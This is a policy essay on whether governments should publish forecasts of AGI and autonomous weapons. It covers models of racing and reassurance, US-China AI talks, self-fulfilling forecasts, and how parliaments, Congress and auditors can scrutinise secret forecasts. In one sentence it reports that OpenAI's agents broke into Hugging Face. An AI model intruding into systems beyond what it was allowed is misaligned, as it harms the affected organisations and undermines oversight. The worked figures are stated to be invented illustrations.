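In the main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9, publishing both sides' capabilities lowers the risk when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6 and raises it above that. When luck plays a large part, rivals that are close gain little by cutting corners on safety, so both stay careful, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks. As the race becomes more decisive, sacrificing a little safety can determine who wins.

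Nobody can measure m for the race to AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a field's development and high near the end. They think states that expect fast, certain progress will believe it is high. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily, and by 1944 the project had cost 0.4 per cent of GDP.

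Publishing a narrow range of early dates for AGI could persuade other governments that the race was nearly over and that every month counted. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model where a government either pauses or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Certainty about what superintelligence requires may encourage a confident leader to race, while uncertainty makes victory less sure for both sides. A ministry should therefore publish its whole range of dates, which it ought to do anyway because the range is wide.

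Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned in 2023 against hype about rapid progress. Their example was excitement about language models when experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That excitement looks much better founded now. A ministry that had kept quiet about forecasts of early human-level AI to avoid adding to the hype would have left its public badly prepared.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite give their theory only a little support. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, hoping that America would give up. Instead, the boasts fed fears of a missile gap, and the United States had built more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. Disclosing the true number of Soviet missiles would probably have slowed the race. On the other hand, the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made President Eisenhower speed up a satellite programme he had not treated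 as urgent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of secrecy between states close in capability, but South Africa was far less capable than the superpowers.

### When rivals can respond

States racing towards AGI can watch each other for years, slow down, and speed up again if the other side cheats. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

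Each company can change its speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, which is a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both companies run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety research:

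> Both companies can agree to go slowly if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β)
>
> Racing at full speed stops being an equilibrium if the hazard is above (1 − g)α

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The companies can't sustain a slowdown below 0.5, and they won't race at full speed for ever above 1. In between, either outcome is possible, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

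A published estimate of the danger could change whether companies race to build superintelligence. In the model, two companies that both put the hazard at 0.3 would race. If good evidence convinced them that it was 0.7, they could hold each other to a slowdown, and at 1.2 neither would want to race at full speed whatever the other did. This supports publishing the chance that superintelligence would harm its builder, as well as the date when it might arrive.

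Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new models secret before release. When the danger is moderate, a slowdown lasts only if each company learns of the other's progress soon enough. With a longer delay, a company could build a big lead before its rival noticed. Secrecy about capabilities therefore makes restraint harder, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found for evenly matched teams.

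The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Armstrong and colleagues model a race with one decision left, while Fudenberg and Koh model one in which there is still time to retaliate. I think the second is closer to the position of the United States and China in 2026, but that would change if either came within weeks of superintelligence. That is a reason to start publishing early, before the figures become dangerous. It also helps that a laggard does not always gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits to catch up before using a risky technology.

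### Reassurance, and why a rival may not believe it

Governments have sometimes raced because they overestimated their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists came to think wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less careful.

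DeepSeek's release of a strong, cheap model in early 2025 caused a milder shock. American technology shares fell, and people called it a new Sputnik moment. Later analysis suggested that anyone who had extended existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. An official forecast based on those trends, published a few months earlier, would have made the release less surprising.

A ministry might fail to calm a rival by publishing that superintelligence is probably decades away, or that it would endanger whoever built it, because a government on the verge of superintelligence would want its rivals to believe the same things.

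Suppose that Chinese analysts see a 40 per cent chance that the United States is within three years of superintelligence. They think that an America that was close would publish a distant date nine times out of ten, to put China off its guard. An America that was not close would do so 95 times out of 100. After reading a distant forecast, they calculate:

> Chance that America is close = (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 39 per cent

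Suppose a rival's analysts see a 40 per cent chance that America is close to AGI, and America then publishes a forecast that AGI is far off. If the analysts think America would almost certainly publish a distant date even if it were close, the forecast lowers their estimate by only one point. Scholars of international relations call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by lying. But if years of scored forecasts have convinced the analysts that an America that was close would publish a distant date only two times in ten, the same forecast lowers their estimate from 40 to 12 per cent. A government would need to build that record before it needs rivals to believe a particular forecast.

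Patell and Guest discuss how a state can make its assurances more believable. It can make it harder to back out later, for instance with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can also make a sacrifice now to show that it is serious. They doubt that either would be enough for a state that might soon dominate everyone else. Embarrassment would matter little compared with dominance, and an aggressive state would willingly make the same sacrifices as a peaceful one to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. Even a sincere government may lose the next election. Patell and Guest see more promise in having a state give up something it recovers only by keeping its word, such as assets placed in escrow.

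But they also point out that a rival seldom needs complete reassurance. It might decide not to attack if it came to doubt somewhat more that AI can bring lasting dominance, that America is about to gain that dominance, or that America would use it to destroy another country. By this reasoning, a published forecast could be useful even if Beijing only half believed it.

Beijing's reaction to recent American warnings about AI is not encouraging. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called on companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, as replying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served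 no one's interest. The poor reception was unsurprising, because the warning about AI was also a warning about China.

Chinese experts gave other reasons at a later forum in Hong Kong. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had said they had slowed their own work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said this had hurt his company competitively. As Patell and Guest would predict, this sacrifice was not enough, because a company that has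 slowed down can speed up again.

Gong's objection is the easiest for a ministry to answer, because government analysts don't sell AI models and can publish the evidence behind a probability. But they serve a state that competes with China, so their word alone would still be weak evidence.

### The tension between transparency and security

If a rival won't take a forecast on trust, the ministry can offer proof, but proof reveals more. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem explains why states so seldom limit their weapons, even though arms races leave both sides poorer. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that one side gains a military advantage. No agreement is possible if, for example, inspectors need enough access for a 70 per cent chance of spotting a violation, but the inspected state can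 safely allow only enough for 50 per cent.

Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction after the 1990s, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince other countries that Iraq was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count on their own, but not armies or air forces.

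The conflict between openness and security is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make, or hard to tell from civilian goods, and for those kept near other secrets. AI software has most of these features. Outsiders can watch the construction of large data centres, as they can with warships, and can monitor the centres' power supply. But a rival would need to know what the known models can do and that no secret ones exist. Patell and Guest regard both as very hard to verify.

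A published probability poses little security risk because it shows a rival nothing about the inside of a data centre, but for the same reason it proves very little. Test results from an unreleased model would be much more convincing and much more useful to a competitor. The ministry should therefore not expect a forecast to replace an inspection, although it can show a rival how the ministry thinks, which inspectors can't observe.

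### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

The US and Chinese governments have begun to exchange some information. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders made this agreement at their September summit and that, according to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That term is too broad to help the two countries compare forecasts, as a shared vocabulary normally would.

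According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September, however, President Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

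After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is slightly different from a rule about military decisions. An unwritten promise also has no agreed criteria for judging whether it has been kept, so neither side could show that the other had broken it.

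It is unclear whether the dialogue has started. Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. Gong wants the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, and forecasters would need much the same list.

Bessent's description covers tests and accidents but not forecasts. Adding forecasts would fit some existing proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that the two countries begin by monitoring AI and sharing information, then open secure channels between senior officials, and only later agree on limits that each can verify. Forecasts could be part of the first stage because they require no inspections. Each government could answer the same ten questions, using the same definitions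 and deadlines, and publish its answers on the same day. This would help officials distinguish disagreements about the technology from mere distrust of each other.

Governments would have to be careful with the word "transparency". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares official documents from both countries and finds at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. It finds strong agreement on transparency, but in these documents the word mostly means telling users about the systems they use, and doesn't include telling a foreign government what a country expects to build.

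It is also unclear whether China is trying to win the race that Americans describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Experts who met in the US Capitol in September 2025 were more cautious. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they thought that China puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries, and that the two countries' different approaches, combined with limited transparency, could lead to miscalculation.

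China may have a secret programme that none of these people know about. If it does not, an American forecast that treats China as a determined competitor could help create one.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

American officials and companies already cite a race with China to justify spending and resist rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a commission advising Congress on China called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. OpenAI has argued that copyright restrictions would harm America's chances against China. *Against racing to AGI* concludes, however, that the two countries have not begun a race to AGI. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the existing race as mainly between US-based companies.

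A published forecast could feed the same process. Suppose that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody reacts to the forecast, and that governments and investors had been assuming 10 per cent. For every point by which the official figure exceeds their assumption, they spend enough to add 0.3 of a point to the true chance:

> The ministry publishes 30 per cent: 30 + 0.3 × (30 − 10) = 36
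>
> It updates its forecast to 36 per cent: 30 + 0.3 × (36 − 10) = 37.8
>
> The figures settle at about 39 per cent: 30 + 0.3 × (39 − 10) ≈ 39

The ministry's forecast of 30 per cent was correct when the analysts wrote it but too low once people had read it. Only a forecast of 39 per cent would still be correct after publication.

The size and direction of the effect depend on what people believed before.

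| What governments and investors assumed | True chance after the ministry publishes 30% | Forecast that stays true once published |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 39% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 24% | 21% |

In the last row, the official forecast is lower than some people had expected, so they spend less and AGI becomes less likely. This may be closer to the present situation than the first row is. Many people who pay for AI research already expect AGI by the early 2030s, and an official 30 per cent chance by 2035 would probably seem low to them.

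The figure of 0.3 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The real figure is probably small for AGI, because companies were spending enormous sums on it long before any ministry published a forecast. It could be larger for autonomous weapons, since defence ministries are the main buyers and say openly that they may follow their rivals. The Gallup poll suggests that voters may also support following rivals.

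A forecast can also help prevent what it describes. For example, a warning about losing control of AI might lead governments to require better safeguards.

Secret forecasts can also speed up an arms race. A government that secretly estimates a rival will field autonomous drones by 2030 may increase its secret weapons budget, and the rival may detect the resulting weapons through spies or satellites. The rival then responds to the weapons without having seen the estimate or the doubts expressed in it.

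By publishing conditional forecasts, a ministry can show readers how much the outcome depends on what they do next. It could give the chance of AGI by 2035 if spending continues on its present path, if spending doubles, and if the leading countries agree to slow down. If the last figure were far below the others, the ministry would also be admitting to rivals that it thought an agreement could work.

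## How legislatures can examine forecasts that stay partly secret

A ministry could make that admission to its own legislators but not to a rival by showing them the figures in private. But legislators would first have to know that the figures existed. In March 2024 the Labour MP John Spellar asked what developments in AI the Ministry of Defence expected in the next couple of years and in the longer term, a question he called "almost impossible". James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, talked about analysing data faster and keeping Wildcat helicopters in the air, and gave no dates (House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, 2024). Spellar then asked how quickly the ministry could introduce the technology, so the MPs did not find out whether it had a forecast.

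### What MPs can demand

An MP can submit a written question with almost no effort and often get an answer within ten days, but the minister decides how much to disclose. In February 2026, Luke Pollard declined to describe a cyber defence project, writing that the ministry does not "routinely provide detailed or ongoing commentary" on how its AI projects develop or perform, according to Parallel Parliament. If the ministry applied that rule to forecasts, it would also withhold their scores, even though an average score does not reveal any source.

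MPs often make evasion easier by asking what "assessment" a minister has made. In March 2026 one MP asked this about the risk of a few overseas countries controlling the most advanced AI. The minister, Pollard, began his answer by saying that AI "presents both risks and opportunities for the UK" (Ministry of Defence, *National Security*, 2026). If the MP had asked on what date the department last revised its estimate of when AGI will arrive, Pollard would have had to give a date, refuse, or admit that there was no estimate, and any of these would have been informative.

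The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026) records a question from April that came closer, about how long the ministry would need to deploy drones that use AI to spot explosives "at scale across the UK's armed forces". But the questioner didn't define "at scale", so a minister could apply the term to fifty drones or five thousand.

Members of a select committee can follow up a poor answer immediately. The Defence Committee can send for people, papers and records, but it can't order a minister to attend, and in practice the ministry decides which secrets to share with it in private session.

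Committee chairs can also write open letters. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote one to the AI minister on 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. She gave the minister two weeks to reply and told him she intended to publish her letter and his response. None of her questions required access to secret material, and she could have asked for a probability in the same way.

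The Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other committees, questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. Its members could ask him what probability he attaches to the word "could" in the AI Security Institute's warning.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has much better access to secrets. Its nine MPs and peers oversee MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Under a written agreement with the Prime Minister, they also examine the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the strategic work of Defence Intelligence. But ministers can withhold especially sensitive material, and the Prime Minister can remove passages from the committee's reports before publication. The agreement dates from 2013, long before the AI Security Institute existed, and the ISC has complained that governments were slow to update it.

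In the UK, a forecast of AGI by the Ministry of Defence's scientific advisers would probably fall outside the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee. The Defence Committee would see it only if the ministry agreed, so it could be that neither committee examines it. The government could prevent this by letting the two committees examine such forecasts together.

The House of Commons as a whole can demand papers by passing a motion. It did this in November 2018 to obtain the government's full legal advice on leaving the European Union. Ministers published only a summary, the House found them in contempt, and they released the full advice the next day. But a government with a secure majority can usually defeat such a motion.

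### What the public can request

Anyone can ask the Ministry of Defence for a forecast under the Freedom of Information Act. Four exemptions matter most.

| Exemption | What it covers | Must officials weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 23 | Information from or about MI5, MI6, GCHQ and similar bodies | No |
| Section 24 | Information that officials need to withhold to protect national security | Yes |
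| Section 26 | Information likely to harm Britain's defence or its armed forces | Yes |
| Section 35 | The formulation of government policy | Yes |

If a forecast about a foreign drone unit relies on an MI6 report, it would almost certainly stay secret under section 23. The ministry would find it much harder to withhold its scientists' estimate of the probability of AGI if they based it on public test scores. It would probably rely on section 35 and argue that officials need to advise ministers frankly. That argument weakens once ministers have made the decision that the forecast informed.

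### What Congress can compel

The American armed services committees can issue subpoenas, hold closed hearings and write reporting duties into law. Their members can read classified annexes without security vetting, though their staff need clearances. If the Pentagon moves every date in its January report on AGI into the annex, these members will know. They could then ask in public why the unclassified text omits the dates, without revealing them.

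Democrats will control the committees by the time the report is due. Greenberg Traurig reports that Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised to have senior officials testify in public more often and to bring back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations.

The Pentagon may resist congressional scrutiny of its forecasts. Bertrand (2025) reported in *Hegseth bars military officials from discussing drug boat strikes with Congress* that staff must get approval before they discuss certain subjects with Congress, including budget plans and reforms to buying weapons. The leaders of the Senate committee, one from each party, said that the defence secretary had not answered two of their letters about the drug boat strikes. Congress can respond by withholding money. The 2026 defence act held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon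 handed over video of the strikes.

Congress may also ask for more reports than it can read. The Pentagon had to send it about 500 in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon now uses AI to help write them, and Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said this had greatly reduced the time they take. If AI drafted a probability, legislators need to know which official checked it and is prepared to defend it, even though AI forecasts aren't necessarily worse than officials' forecasts.

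The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, can read some of the forecasts on legislators' behalf. According to GAO, it issued a sensitive report on the Pentagon's AI plans in February 2022, then published a version without the material the Pentagon had deemed sensitive. It could audit a set of forecasts in the same way. However, GAO lets the audited department decide what counts as sensitive, so a committee should read both versions and check that the department made the cuts to protect sources rather than its reputation.

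### Lists of approvals and waivers

Congress already requires the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) describes officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Under *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the Pentagon must send the defence committees four lists of lethal autonomous weapons every year until 2029: those approved, those given waivers, those under review and those that failed review. The second set is due by 31 December 2026.

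These lists would give a forecaster the base rate that outsiders lack. Suppose that they showed six approvals, two refusals and three waivers over several years:

> Share of completed reviews that ended in approval: 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 75 per cent
>
> Share of permitted weapons that skipped the review: 3 ÷ (6 + 3) = 33 per cent

The first figure would probably be too high for a new and controversial weapon, because officials may not submit one they expect to fail. The second would show how often the rules had been overridden because of urgency.

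The main lists must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. The law requires the Pentagon to send the lists to the committees but not to publish them, whereas section 1535 requires it to publish the main text of the AGI report. The first set of lists also covers whatever earlier period the defence secretary considers relevant, which gives him some control over the base rate.

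In the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the United States Congress added a faster reporting duty. The Pentagon must tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days and give the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require another notice if the Pentagon extends the waiver. A one-year waiver issued in November 2026 could therefore be extended until 2030 without appearing on a later list. They suggest requiring a notice for every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

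The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive. If the Pentagon met the president's September deadline for an update but didn't announce the change, committee members should know about it even though the public doesn't.

### What committees and auditors have found

Spellar's sub-committee did not finish its inquiry before the 2024 election, so the new House of Commons Defence Committee completed it. Its report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), describes a "say-do gap" in which ministers and commanders talked about AI as a technology that would transform war, while the ministry still treated it as a novelty. The ministry's 2022 AI strategy set few targets with dates. The ministry missed one of these, which was to have cloud computing for Secret data by the end of that year. It also had a plan for carrying out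 the strategy but had not published it.

The committee found that parts of the strategy, which sorted uses of AI into categories such as "AI next" and "AI future", were already out of date. Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, told MPs that Ukraine had proved one of the "future" uses, planning military operations, within 18 months. The ministry had in effect made a wrong forecast, but nobody could work out how wrong because the categories had no dates attached.

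The House of Commons Defence Committee thought it "extraordinarily difficult to predict" how AI would develop during the strategy's lifetime. It asked the ministry to report the most important developments since 2022. It would have learned more by also asking what officials had expected in 2022, because a list of developments written afterwards can't show whether anyone predicted them. The committee published *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) on 4 April, twelve weeks after its report.

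MPs also found that responsibility for AI was "diffuse". The head of the Defence AI Centre was a one-star officer (a brigadier in the army), and some witnesses didn't know where the centre was or whether it had a building. This may make it hard for a committee to identify and question whoever wrote a forecast.

Pentagon oversight has similar weaknesses. GAO reported on 14 October 2026 that the division responsible for safe and ethical AI use had filled three of its ten posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that officials didn't expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

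That council had no charter setting how often it should meet. The committee writing the January report on AGI is better protected because the law requires it to meet every three months, but like the council, it has no staff of its own.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which find targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and that three didn't know whether anyone would monitor them continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody keeps records of how an American weapon behaves, it may never be possible to check whether a forecast about its behaviour was right.

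The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the report came out. It is more worrying that GAO still lists as open a 2023 recommendation that the Pentagon make somebody responsible for identifying its AI workforce. GAO says the Pentagon sent a plan in August 2024. GAO can report that the Pentagon has ignored its advice, but only Congress can make it comply. In October 2026 GAO asked Congress to order the Pentagon to act, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports.

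### Finland's Committee for the Future

British and American committees mostly examine what departments have done. Finland's parliament also has a Committee for the Future, which it set up in 1993 and later made permanent. Once each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee's 17 members write a response. The committee also commissions studies. One from 2013 ranked 100 emerging technologies by their likely importance, and a second edition in 2018 reviewed how they had progressed.

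Members of a parliamentary committee on the future get used to debating long-term questions, and they can return to the same one every few years. But the committee rarely handles legislation, doesn't control the defence budget and has no special right to see secret intelligence. A British version could examine AGI forecasts quite well, but it would still need help from the Intelligence and Security Committee with forecasts of foreign weapons.

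### Five levels of disclosure

A ministry has more choices than secrecy and publication. The following entry is invented, and so are its country, figures and sources.

In an example forecast, Question 12 is whether, by 31 December 2030, Country A will have used drones in combat that select and attack crewed vehicles with no person approving each target. The answer will be yes if a United Nations inquiry, or two independent studies of wreckage, find before the end of 2032 that it did. The estimated probability is 35 per cent, up from 20 per cent six months ago, and confidence is low. The estimate is based on two trials in which the drones, with their radio links switched off, found and struck vehicles. Engineering staff put the probability at 15 per cent because the drones have hit only parked vehicles. A successful trial against moving vehicles would raise the estimate, and an order for long-range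 radio links would lower it. The forecast affects a decision on £90 million for guns that shoot down drones. Its sources are an engineer at the test range and satellite images of the second trial.

The table shows who would learn what at each level.

| Level | What a committee sees | What the public sees | Who could score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | The ministry |
| Secret briefing | The whole entry, perhaps without the sources | Nothing, perhaps not even that the question exists | The ministry and the committee |
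| Public summary | The summary, unless it also gets a briefing | "Some states may use more autonomous drones in the coming decade" | The ministry |
| Public probabilities with a secret annex | The whole entry, perhaps without the sources | The question, test, both probabilities, confidence, the dissenting 15 per cent and the £90 million | Anyone |
| Full release | Everything | Everything, including the engineer | Anyone |

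Full release would be indefensible here, because Country A would arrest the engineer. It would do much less harm for a forecast of AGI that rested on public evidence. A ministry can therefore set the level of secrecy separately for each question, instead of classifying the whole set at the level of its most sensitive question.

A public summary of a secret forecast is in one way worse than a secret briefing, because it gives readers an impression of the threat and no means of checking it. Officials can drop a caveat without outsiders noticing, as they did before the invasion of Iraq. A Senate committee compared the secret and public texts on Iraq's weapons, but only after the war. A committee with access to both versions of a forecast should compare them before publication and confirm that the probabilities and dissents match.

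Publishing the probabilities with a secret annex keeps the engineer's name secret, but a rise of 15 percentage points soon after the trials could still alert Country A's security service. The reason for the dissent also has to go in the annex, because only a person who knew about the trials could have written it. For an entry like this, the ministry might delay publication by a year or two, or withhold the entry and publish the number of entries it has withheld. The ISC could check that publishing each withheld entry would expose a source.

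### Questions that need no secret access

A committee could put these questions to a minister in an open hearing:

- What definition of AGI, or of an autonomous weapon, does the forecast use, and has it changed since the last one?
- When did analysts last revise the probability?
- Did any office disagree, and by how many points?
- How many of the ministry's past forecasts have reached their deadlines, and what was their average Brier score?
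- Which spending decision or treaty position would change if the probability doubled or halved?

The ministry could answer all five questions about the invented entry without naming Country A. It could read out the definition and say that analysts had revised the figure within the past six months, that one office's estimate was 20 points lower, and that £90 million for guns depended on the result. The average score would cover many other forecasts, so it would reveal almost nothing about this one.

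Poor answers would be useful too. If the ministry says that no office disagreed about a forecast of AGI by 2035, somebody has probably played down the differences. If it says that no decision would change, it may have produced the number only because Parliament asked for one.

### Whether legislators know enough

Officials might object that politicians can't judge forecasts of a technology that experts themselves misjudge. Some evidence supports this. Baroness Berger restated a possible date for superintelligence as an expected one within minutes, and nobody asked Lord Ranger where his dates came from. Spellar did not press Cartlidge when he answered a question about the future by talking about a helicopter.

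But none of these mistakes came from ignorance of machine learning, since any careful listener could have asked "How likely?" or "Who says so?" Legislators also notice when an answer is empty. When Cartlidge offered "context-appropriate human involvement" in place of a definition of human control, he had to break off because the MP Jesse Norman was laughing, according to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee. Cartlidge then explained it much more clearly with the example of a naval gun that fires by itself once its crew has set the limits.

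Senators did better at a hearing in May 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Joni Ernst told Michael that Directive 3000.09 was not designed for the speed at which the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions. Michael said he expected the policy to change more often.

Committees can also use outside experts. The House of Commons Defence Committee appointed a professor of strategy as its adviser and drew on 22 written submissions. Several submissions came from companies that sell AI to armed forces and would gain if the ministry bought more of it, so outside advice may be biased. Congress had independent advisers in its Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995.

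Members would still benefit from some technical training. A member who doesn't understand probability may accuse analysts of failure when an event they gave a 35 per cent chance happens. An hour's training made volunteers in the Good Judgment Project better calibrated, and MPs could find time for something similar. MPs could also write down their own probabilities before hearing the ministry's, which would make them think about what the question means.

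Expertise is less useful for deciding how to respond to a forecast. An engineer can estimate the chance that a drone will choose its own targets, but has no special authority on whether a 35 per cent chance justifies spending £90 million, or on whether Britain should build such a drone. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the May hearing that setting limits on the technology was part of Congress's job.

### Whether secret briefings silence legislators

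A legislator who learns something in a secret briefing may be less free to discuss it publicly than one who never attended. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, who had attacked the Pentagon's forecasting market, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said "No, sir". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents that June.

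A minister could use a briefing on forecasts in the same way, by telling the most persistent critics a secret number and then objecting whenever they discussed the subject. Members of the ISC also can't publish without the Prime Minister's clearance. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019. He did not clear it until after the general election that December, and the public didn't see it until July 2020.

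Refusing secret briefings would be a poor remedy, because nobody outside the government could then check what it had withheld. Committees can reduce the problem by asking their public questions first and going into private session afterwards, so that members don't have to remember which facts they may repeat. They can also agree in advance on a few details they may always publish, such as the number of secret forecasts, the date of the last revision and the average score.

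Suppose that the ISC examined 20 secret forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Six of the events had happened, and the analysts' average Brier score was 0.15. The committee could compare this with the score of somebody who had given every event a 30 per cent chance:

> Score for always answering 30 per cent: 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21
>
> Improvement: 1 − (0.15 ÷ 0.21) = 29 per cent

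The committee could publish the 29 per cent figure without identifying any country or weapon. If the figure fell to zero the next year, the committee could tell the public that the ministry's secret forecasts had become no better than a constant guess.
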